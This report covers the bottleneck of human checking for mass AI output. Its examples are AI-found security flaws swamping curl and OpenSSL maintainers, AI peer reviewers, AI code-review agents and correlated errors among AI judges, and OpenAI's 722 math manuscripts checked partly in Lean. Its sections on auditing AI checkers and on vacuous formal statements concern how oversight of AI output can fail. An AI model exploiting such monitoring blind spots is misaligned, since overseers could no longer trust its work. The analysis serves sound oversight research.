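| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 | 23 |

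Six outside security firms did nearly all the assessing. They reproduced each flaw, judged its severity and wrote a report for the maintainers. They concentrated on flaws that the model had rated high or critical, so the first two columns are close in the second and third rows. Of the 1,596 reports that had gone out by May, Anthropic sent 1,129 without an independent check because the maintainers had asked for them that way. The 1,596 reports went to 281 projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

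The model was better at finding flaws than at rating them. Of the 1,752 high-rated findings that people assessed, 165 were not real and another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them. The remaining 1,094, or 62.4%, were confirmed as high or critical. Anthropic used that rate to project that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 high-rated findings would be high or critical. The projection holds only if the unassessed findings resemble the assessed ones. If the firms started with the most convincing cases, the true number is lower.

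Between May and November, the share of suspected flaws that the outside firms had assessed rose from 8% to 17%. But the number still unassessed grew by half, to 31,590, because the models produced more than three new findings for each one the firms assessed. Even if the models found nothing more, the firms would need nearly three years at their recent pace to assess everything that Anthropic has not already sent directly to maintainers.

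Anthropic calls this human assessment the rate-limiting step, which is true of the number of confirmed reports it can send. The maintainers, however, limit how much software gets repaired. They received reports between six and seven times as fast as patches came out, and the number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Paying for more outside assessment would mostly lengthen that queue, though it could still help projects with no backlog.

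Other steps usually take longer than writing the patch. The high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that average presumably covers only flaws already patched. Companies using one of Anthropic's public security tools on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, by Anthropic's count. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Those organisations have staff whose job is to fix their own code. An open-source maintainer has to fit each report around other work, and will usually assess it again before changing anything, even if an outside firm has already done so.

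Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to slow its disclosures so that they could design patches. Anthropic now considers maintainers' existing workloads when deciding whom to contact. It has also moved some of the assessment to maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the OSS Scanner, a service launched in October that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the findings themselves. This gets more flaws to the people who can repair them, but the sorting takes up the time of maintainers, who have less of it than Anthropic does.

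### Can outsiders trust the counts?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He suspected something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic does not appear to have answered him directly, but its May post had already given three reasons for the low number of patches: maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before details become public, Anthropic was probably missing some patches, and the reports were adding to an overloaded system.

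The first reason no longer applies, because by 2 November every report in the May count was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, 967 of them would still lack a known patch, apart from any that Anthropic has since withdrawn or removed as duplicates. Overload is the more likely explanation, together with maintainers deciding that some flaws aren't worth fixing.

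Anthropic keeps the details of unpatched flaws private because attackers could use them. Instead, it publishes a ledger with a coded fingerprint for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later reveals a finding, anyone can check that the text matches its fingerprint. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding since publishing the fingerprint, but not that the flaw is real or serious. In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them, so nobody outside could tell why the model's ratings ran high.

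Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. His later analysis, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes because it uses the entries marked as fixed in the public ledger instead of the dashboard's total of 629. It also treats about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. Maintainers may still have spent time on the same flaw twice, because Anthropic had already reported many of the duplicates before it noticed them.

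VulnCheck makes a stronger argument when it questions the share of findings judged valid, 94.2%. That figure includes duplicates, flaws somebody had already reported, and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix. It measures how often the model describes a real flaw, but a maintainer needs to know how often a report requires action.

### Confirming a flaw and acting on it

The two rates can be very far apart. In November 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations, received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from the OSS Scanner in a single email. Daniel Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the verdicts of the team he leads:

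| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

The scanner had identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), close to the rate that Anthropic's outside firms found. Only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities, partly because the curl team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. But the team still had to decide on each of the 45 and then repair the 41 real problems. When Stenberg wrote about them, 11 were still pending.

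OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, has a similar ratio across all its reports. A little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months led to 43 published vulnerabilities, or roughly one in ten. By its own account in Infosecurity Magazine, OpenSSL received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Some AI reports are well worth the time. The security company AISLE used an automated analyser to find all 12 of the security issues that OpenSSL fixed in one release, and OpenSSL thanked it for the quality of its reports.

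The curl maintainers have received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving some use of AI. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October, Stenberg (2026) says assessing each report takes "hours to days", while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. By mid-November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Before the scanner's batch arrived, about 43% of the year's reports had described ordinary bugs.

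Stenberg also says that better reports take longer to check. In earlier years, curl received many invented reports, which cited functions that didn't exist and crashes that didn't happen, so a maintainer could reject one after looking up the function. Such reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026. A typical report now describes real behaviour, often with a small program that reproduces it, and runs to hundreds of lines. The maintainer has to work out whether anyone would use the software that way, whether an attacker would gain anything, whether the documentation already warns against it and whether somebody else has reported it. AI systems, like human reporters, are still poor at telling vulnerabilities from other bugs. According to OpenSSL's account, showing that nobody can exploit a flaw is often harder than showing that somebody can.

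If 50 of the 70 reports in a month at OpenSSL's peak were nonsense that a maintainer could reject in 15 minutes each, and the other 20 took five hours each, checking them all would take about 113 hours. If all 70 were plausible and took five hours each, the total would be 350 hours, about what two people work in a month. The month with more accurate reports would take about three times as long to check, even though the number of reports is the same.

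Producing reports costs far less than reviewing them. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each, far less time than a curl report takes, would require 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

### Rewards, demonstrations and filters

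Software projects used to pay for reports because finding a flaw took a person so much time. When a scanner can produce findings with little effort, the same reward encourages people to submit as many as they can. curl stopped paying on 1 February 2026, and Google has also ended some rewards. Invented reports to curl then stopped, but volume remained a problem because accurate reports soon pushed the total back up. The models were improving over the same months, so ending the rewards may not be why the invented reports stopped.

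In July, curl tried an intake limit, a cap on how much work is admitted for review, of zero. The project accepted no vulnerability reports that month, though paying support customers kept their usual service. Stenberg wrote afterwards that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while (post included in Stenberg (2026), *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The maintainers rested and returned to work that the reports had crowded out. No emergency arose, and one report sent to his private email went unanswered. He conceded that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything, and that reports might have piled up for August. By late October he was again describing the key maintainers as overloaded.

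The curl team then enlarged its audit budget. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity in curl has had to report it publicly, so that outsiders can help to assess and fix it. Each report takes the same amount of work, but more people can share it. Public reporting also gives attackers a little longer to use a known flaw before the fix is out, so high and critical reports remain private. The team considered dismissing low-severity reports, but the international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities allows appeals, so another body could publish reports the team refused.

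GitHub asks for a working demonstration of the flaw. This filters out invented crashes well and moves some of the work to the sender. It is a weaker filter against current AI, which Stenberg says can build a demonstration with a prompt or two. The scanner's 45 findings came with programs to reproduce them, and the maintainers still judged that 40 were not vulnerabilities. A demonstration shows that the software does something unexpected, but working out whether that puts anyone in danger takes hours.

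Filtering before submission can save maintainers far more, depending on what the filter removes. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 reports. Anthropic's outside firms rejected only 367 of the 6,376 findings they assessed, so removing only the false findings would have shortened the maintainers' queue by about 6%. Reducing thousands of findings that accurate to 99 would also require removing duplicates and real but unimportant flaws. The filter will make some mistakes, and maintainers never see the reports it holds back. The sender could have experts assess a random sample of those reports to estimate how many serious flaws are being lost.

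Money can also buy reviewing time. In March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others funded $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers assess and repair flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. At about $72 an hour, the rate in the Contrast Security example, the whole sum would pay for some 35,000 five-hour assessments, which is fewer than the number of suspected flaws Glasswing alone has produced. As in code review, new reviewers would first have to learn the code.

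### Flow-by-Flow

Naito's Flow-by-Flow proposal of August 2026 would make the intake limit permanent and charge for exceeding it. Naito designed it for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which are in much the same position as maintainers. The institution fixes the hours its reviewers will spend each week, say 100, and carries unfinished work over to the next week, never asking them to go faster. Ordinary submissions join the queue directly, but people who send unusually many submissions, or unusually burdensome ones, have to pay first.

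To set the price without reading the content, the institution counts features such as pages, claims and references, and divides each count by the median for past submissions. If x is the result for each feature and w its weight, then

score = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

With all weights at 1, an ordinary submission scores 1, and one with twice the median on three features scores 8. A submission with ten times the median on the first feature and a fifth of the median on the other two scores 10, because low counts can't offset a high one.

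Naito's proposal requires a wait for each submission, and the person who waits must be someone whose identity the institution has verified. Naito rejects fees because a sum large enough to deter a rich company would shut out everybody else. Each submission needs its own wait so that nobody can cover a thousand submissions by waiting once. Anthropic's email with 45 findings would have required 45 waits. Instead, Stenberg did the extra work, splitting the email into separate reports and filing them over several days to spare his team.

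The number of security reports would be a poor guide to the work of checking them. AI-written reports are long whether the issue is simple or complex, and a short report of a subtle flaw can take days to check. Naito concedes that nobody has tested a score of reviewing effort against real reviewing times in any field. The cap protects reviewers even if the score is useless, because it limits the hours they actually work. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the whole design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and better tools alone. In most of the simulations, that advantage disappeared if the design's effect on reviewers' load faded within about six years.

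The cap doesn't shorten the queue. A project with 100 hours a week can assess 20 reports if each takes five hours. Suppose 40 arrive each week and, as at OpenSSL, one in ten describes a real vulnerability. The project then gets to two of the four real vulnerabilities reported each week. After a year the backlog is 1,040 reports, and a new one would wait a year for its turn. The project can raise the price of submitting until fewer people do, but then some valid reports never arrive.

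Delay also does more harm in security than in the fields Naito had in mind. A patent applicant loses little by waiting because the application keeps its original filing date. While a report of a software flaw waits, the flaw stays unfixed, and someone else running a similar model may find it.

Naito rules out sorting by content because software would make mistakes and people would use up the hours that the cap is meant to protect. But curl's experience suggests that people can do a rough sort in little time. Stenberg says the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. A project could therefore reserve hours for the apparently serious reports and cap only the rest, at least until there are too many reports to look at each one even briefly. In autumn 2026, one report among the hundreds described a flaw so serious that the maintainers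 brought their next release forward by a few weeks. curl had published only two other flaws of that severity since 2021, and a queue that ignored content would have given this report no priority.

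## AI reviewers in science and software

Unlike human reviewers, AI reviewers can keep pace with AI output, because an organisation that runs twice as many AI agents can also run twice as many AI reviewers. People could then read only the outputs that AI reviewers flag or disagree about and spend the rest of their time testing the reviewers.

An AI reviewer could help people catch many more faults. With 8,000 daily outputs, 160 of them faulty, the illustrative team's 360 random checks catch about five faults. If an AI reviewer reads everything first and flags 75% of the faulty outputs and, by mistake, 3% of the sound ones, the team receives 120 real faults and 235 false alarms, and has time to check all 355. At their usual rate of recognising 70% of the real faults they check, people catch 84 a day instead of five. But if the AI reviewer flagged 10% of the sound outputs, about 900 flags would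 arrive each day and the team would have time to check only 40% of them.

AI reviewers seem able to find about 75% of known bugs in code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five findings from Claude Opus 5 included 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. The average of the two rose from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 71.9% for Opus 5 in July, at a cost of $2.97, apparently per change. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 code changes with known security flaws. Grok 4.6 found the flaw in 78.1% of them and GLM 5.3 in 74.7%. Both tests use only faults that somebody eventually noticed, so they don't measure how often AI reviewers find faults that people miss.

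*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for science. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. People would read the brief and judge whether the research is worthwhile, while AI systems would re-run the code and recalculate the statistics in the appendix. Re-running an analysis is a stronger check than a tired reviewer skimming the methods section. But Kostakos presents no evidence that AI systems can do this reliably, and leaves open who would audit them.

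### What 45 scientists thought of AI reviews

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. *Nature* and its sister journals had published the papers along with the human reviewers' reports. The researchers gave the original manuscripts, with any code and supplementary files, to AI reviewers based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. A scientist in the relevant field then judged whether each human or AI criticism was correct, significant and well supported, and picked the best and worst human review of each paper. The table gives averages across papers.

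| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their criticisms met all three standards. Only GPT-5.2's lead in that share was statistically significant, and it was partly due to the instructions. The researchers told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms and leave out minor ones, while the human reviewers had no such limit. In total, the top-rated human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did.

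The ratings are also uncertain. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. They could tell which reviews came from AI, and this may have influenced their ratings. Because every paper was eventually published, the study can't show whether AI reviewers would recognise one that deserved rejection.

Kim and colleagues used the scientists' comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common was not knowing a field's customs. One AI reviewer criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN normally keep internal. Another complained that a paper on air pollution ignored a known bias, although the paper contained an equation to correct for it. But the AI reviewers also did work that people skip. One read a paper's code and found that the main text and the algorithm described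 its central method differently. The scientist assessing that review was impressed, and said checking code takes too long to do regularly.

### Overlap and blind spots

Kim and colleagues also compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in other reviews of the same paper. They counted two criticisms as matching if they described the same fault in the same part of the paper. Matches made up 20.9% of pairs from two different AI reviewers, 3.4% of pairs from two people, and 5.1% of pairs from one AI reviewer and one person.

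Part of that gap comes from the number of criticisms in each review, which averaged about four for the AI reviewers and nine for the human ones. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and agree on all of them, four of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%. If they each make nine, again with full agreement, nine of 81 pairs match, or 11%. Even allowing for this, the AI reviewers overlapped with one another much more than the human reviewers did.

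Reviewers who notice the same things probably miss the same things too, so a second AI reviewer is likely to add less than a second person. But overlap in what reviewers notice is only indirect evidence of overlap in what they miss, since two perfect reviewers would write identical lists, and two reviewers with completely different lists could still both miss a fatal error. Measuring what reviewers miss together requires work with known faults, and nobody has a full list of the faults in these 82 papers.

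The three AI reviewers together made 46.3% of the criticisms that the human reviewers made, although they commented on the same part of the paper for 83.0% of them. An editor who replaced three people with three AI reviewers would lose about half of the people's criticisms but gain some new ones. No person had made 26% of the AI criticisms, and about four-fifths of those were correct.

### A conference with 22,977 AI reviews

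In 2025, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence tried AI review on live submissions to its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system, which reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review phase in less than a day, for under $1 each. At an hour per paper, one person would need more than eleven working years. The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, and then criticised and revised its draft review.

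In a survey about the AI reviews, 53.9% of respondents found them useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a person would likely have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Almost as many, 46.6%, agreed that it had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Respondents chose whether to take part, so their opinions may not be typical.

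The pilot didn't reduce the need for human reviewers. Every paper still had at least two human reviews, and the conference recruited more than 28,000 people to its committees. Some respondents complained that the AI reviews were long and dwelt on minor problems, so the pilot may have given reviewers more to read.

Biswas and colleagues ran a more direct test by having an AI model insert 783 flaws into published papers. Their full review system caught 63.9% of them, while a single prompt asking for a review caught 42.9%. The full system caught 76.4% of the flaws in correctness but only 44.8% of those concerning a paper's significance. It had detected some of the missed flaws at an earlier stage but left them out of the final review. No people reviewed the altered papers, so it is unclear whether they would have done better.

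### Agents that review code

Most of the evidence on software comes from what happened to code after review. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests from a collection of AI-written changes on GitHub. They compared outcomes for the 2,456 that received comments but no formal approval, rejection or request for changes.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Abandoned | Still open |
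|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Mostly agents | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Agents and people equally | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| Mostly people | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Changes that only agents had reviewed were much less likely to be merged. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that agents can't replace human reviewers, but selection may explain part of the gap. Maintainers probably comment on the changes they want, so a change with comments only from agents may be one that no maintainer cared about, and it might have been abandoned whoever reviewed it. A low merge rate can also be a good result if the changes were bad.

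Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that unhelpful comments were to blame. In 60.2% of the abandoned changes that only agents had reviewed, at most 30% of the comments concerned a serious or important problem. But they didn't examine the comments on merged changes, which may have been just as unhelpful. A fairer test would assign changes to human or AI reviewers at random and count the faults each group missed.

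Some organisations also have agents review their own work. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a November survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it.

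In the same survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verified the problems that an AI reviewer flagged. This removes false alarms but can't reveal faults the AI reviewer missed. Organisations could find some of those by recording the defects that reach users, but only 22% of respondents said theirs did.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

Adding AI reviewers catches fewer extra faults when the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if at least half of each reviewer's misses are faults that all three miss, at least 10% of faults get past all of them.

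The table extends the example to other numbers of checkers. In the last column, the misses that aren't shared are independent.

| Number of checkers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if half of each checker's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Increasing the number of AI checkers from three to ten barely lowers the joint miss rate here. Adding one person who misses 40% of faults, twice as many as each AI checker, would reduce it from 10.1% to about 4%, provided the person's misses were independent of the AI's. However, the person would have to read everything that the AI checkers passed, which is the work the organisation was trying to avoid.

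Checkers have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same items. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is likely when a model reviews code from another model of the same family, because both learned from similar data. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

Switching to a different model may not help enough. *PROBE* (2026), a study of AI agents that look for bugs, ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on code with bugs that human maintainers had identified. Another model found only 5% of the bugs that Luna had missed in all nine runs. It would have found 12% to 17% of them if its finds had been spread at random among bugs of the same type. Some bugs may be hard for any model to find, but whatever the reason, they still go undetected.

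Researchers have measured the same problem in AI judges, which rate answers or choose between them. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, then

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their error correlation was 0.56, so the three provided about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. Adding weaker models made a panel more independent, but a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the original three. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between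 language models and a different kind of AI judge, so passing difficult cases from one to the other gained little.

Having people read only the items on which AI judges disagree works less well when the judges make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 items, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They agreed unanimously on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%. A person who read only the disputed items would still have to read 681 and would miss the 29 on which all the judges gave the same wrong answer.

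The test probably exaggerates the problem for clear-cut work. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. Several of the models were also old by 2026. But Hossain and colleagues found an even higher correlation among newer, more accurate models, so better models don't necessarily make more independent errors.

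### Measuring an AI checker with few human hours

Even with a small audit budget, a team can roughly estimate how much an AI reviewer misses by rechecking a random sample of the outputs it passed. In the example at the start of this section, the AI reviewer passes 7,645 outputs a day, 40 of them faulty. Suppose the team uses 60 of its 360 daily checks for this sample, leaving about 55 flagged outputs unread each day. At its usual detection rate, the team would find a missed fault every four or five days. After 20 working days it would have found about four, and could say with 95% confidence only that the AI reviewer passes between 10 and 93 faulty outputs a day.

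Planting known faults measures an AI reviewer's detection rate sooner and more precisely. If the reviewer catches 75 of 100 planted faults, its detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 65% and 83%. The faults take work to create, but nobody has to search for them afterwards. The same 100 faults can also test several AI reviewers together. If three reviewers each miss 20 and their errors are independent, about one fault should get past all three. If ten do, the reviewers tend to miss the same faults, and the organisation can see which ones.

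The two methods complement each other because rechecking uses real faults but finds few of them, while planting provides plenty of faults that may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

Kim and colleagues used human labels in this way to count matching criticisms. They had 65,704 pairs to compare, too many to read, so they used GPT-5.4 and tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of those that didn't match. They used those rates to correct its counts:

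true share = (reported share + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.871 + 0.968 − 1)

GPT-5.4 classified 6.0% of the pairs from two human reviewers as matches, and the correction lowered this to 3.4%. The correction depends heavily on a few labels, because the 96.8% comes from three mistakes on 94 pairs. With two mistakes, the corrected figure would have been about 4.5%, and with four, about 2%. The test set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-5.4 made errors on them at the same rate. A small human-labeled sample is therefore most useful when it includes every kind of item the AI will judge.

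Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. When they used 100 labelled examples to choose how to combine the judges' votes, the method chose a simple majority on all eight external datasets. Kohli found that more sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Human labels can be used to measure how much the judges miss together, but not to fill in the information they lack.

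Neither rechecking nor planting reveals much about rare faults. At 8,000 outputs a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about every 12 working days. A month of rechecking 60 passed outputs a day would have roughly a 1% chance of including one.

Unfamiliar faults are even harder to test for, because people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. When they recheck a passed output, they may also overlook the same faults as the AI reviewer. The organisation would then measure a low miss rate and not notice the problem until a fault caused damage. A new version of the AI system that produces the work can introduce such faults, so a test of the reviewer on last month's output may not apply to this month's.

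## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument against fixed rules. It doesn't miss the same errors as the AI model that wrote the argument, and it can check a thousand pages without taking any of a reviewer's time. Once a proof passes, people only have to read the theorem to know that it is true, so a small audit budget could cover much more work than in code review.

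On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, and "many" of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share at 42%. If that means 42% of the 372 problems, about 156 had a complete Lean proof and about 216 did not.

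The announcement contained no warning about errors, but the notes published with the manuscripts included a caution that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release. In August, OpenAI had published ten results, all with Lean proofs, and in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* it took responsibility for their correctness. By October, it had about 16 times as many results with Lean proofs, but the share of results that had them had fallen from 100% to 42%. The share checked fell in the same way at the software company that doubled its output.

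### How a proof assistant works

First, a person or an AI system writes the theorem in Lean, where every term has an exact definition. Most of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that mathematicians have built over years.

The author then supplies a proof, which is a sequence of steps. Each step applies an allowed rule to an assumption, a definition or something already proved. For example, if every multiple of 4 is even and 12 is a multiple of 4, a rule lets the author conclude that 12 is even.

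Finally, a small program called the kernel goes through the sequence. It accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules and the steps together establish the stated theorem.

People can accept a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, as long as they trust the kernel that checked it. An AI system can try thousands of bad arguments without taking up a reviewer's time, because the kernel rejects them all. The kernel is short enough for experts to examine, and programmers have written independent versions that can check the same proof.

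Lean lets an author skip steps. The command "sorry" makes it accept a claim without proof, which is useful in unfinished work. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean treats as true, and a false axiom makes it possible to prove anything. Both are easy to find, because Lean flags any use of "sorry" and can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Quartz (2026) reported that the August proofs contained neither.

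### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For an even number n, here is the correct conclusion in Lean, followed by a mistaken one:

```
∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n
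```

The two lines differ by one symbol. The first means that there are two numbers that are both prime and add up to n. The second means that there are two numbers that add up to n *if* they are both prime. To prove the second, an author can choose 4 and 4 for every n. Since 4 isn't prime, the condition is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The kernel would accept this proof for every even number, even though it has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

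Definitions can mislead as well. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. The theorem that a − b is never less than zero is therefore true of Lean's natural numbers but false in ordinary arithmetic. Impossible assumptions can also mislead. If a theorem assumes a number is both above 2 and below 2, any conclusion follows, because no such number exists.

How long it takes to check a statement depends on how many unfamiliar definitions it uses. One of the October results is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function involved, which leaves little room for a mistake. An expert would need much longer to check a statement that required pages of new definitions.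 Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The Lean proof may also differ from the paper that people read. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and released both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that one of the paper's intermediate results is stronger than what the Lean code proves. The main theorem is probably unaffected. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who used that intermediate result from the paper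 would be relying on something no computer had checked.

Proof assistants also don't check whether a result is important or who deserves credit for it. One of the August results, on how tightly balls can be packed in a space of many dimensions, had a valid Lean proof. But according to Scientific American, an argument presented as original had first appeared in a 2016 paper.

### What mathematicians have found since October

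OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found the issues.

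Errors spread when new papers build on one another. One 62-page manuscript in the release is about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. It depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed at the time. If each of the three papers had an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, the manuscript's conclusion would have an 86% chance of being sound.

The weaker Riemann result has held up best. Human experts had worked through its argument by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI had also released a second manuscript with a less ambitious version of the theorem. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Alexander Dunn, a mathematician whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said he believed this version was correct, though he and others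 were still reviewing it.

72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports that a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, had still not passed review in late November. One number theorist said the result simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's checking must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find mistakes and have found few. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised in the first days are 2.4% of the total, but this is a poor guide to the real error rate, because people find errors only in papers they read closely, and some of these are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his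 favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

An earlier test gives some reason for that concern. In February, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems, without Lean proofs, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts commented, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct but accepted that one it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The October model is much stronger, so its error rate is probably lower, but OpenAI's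 confidence in an unformalised proof is still weak evidence that the proof is correct.

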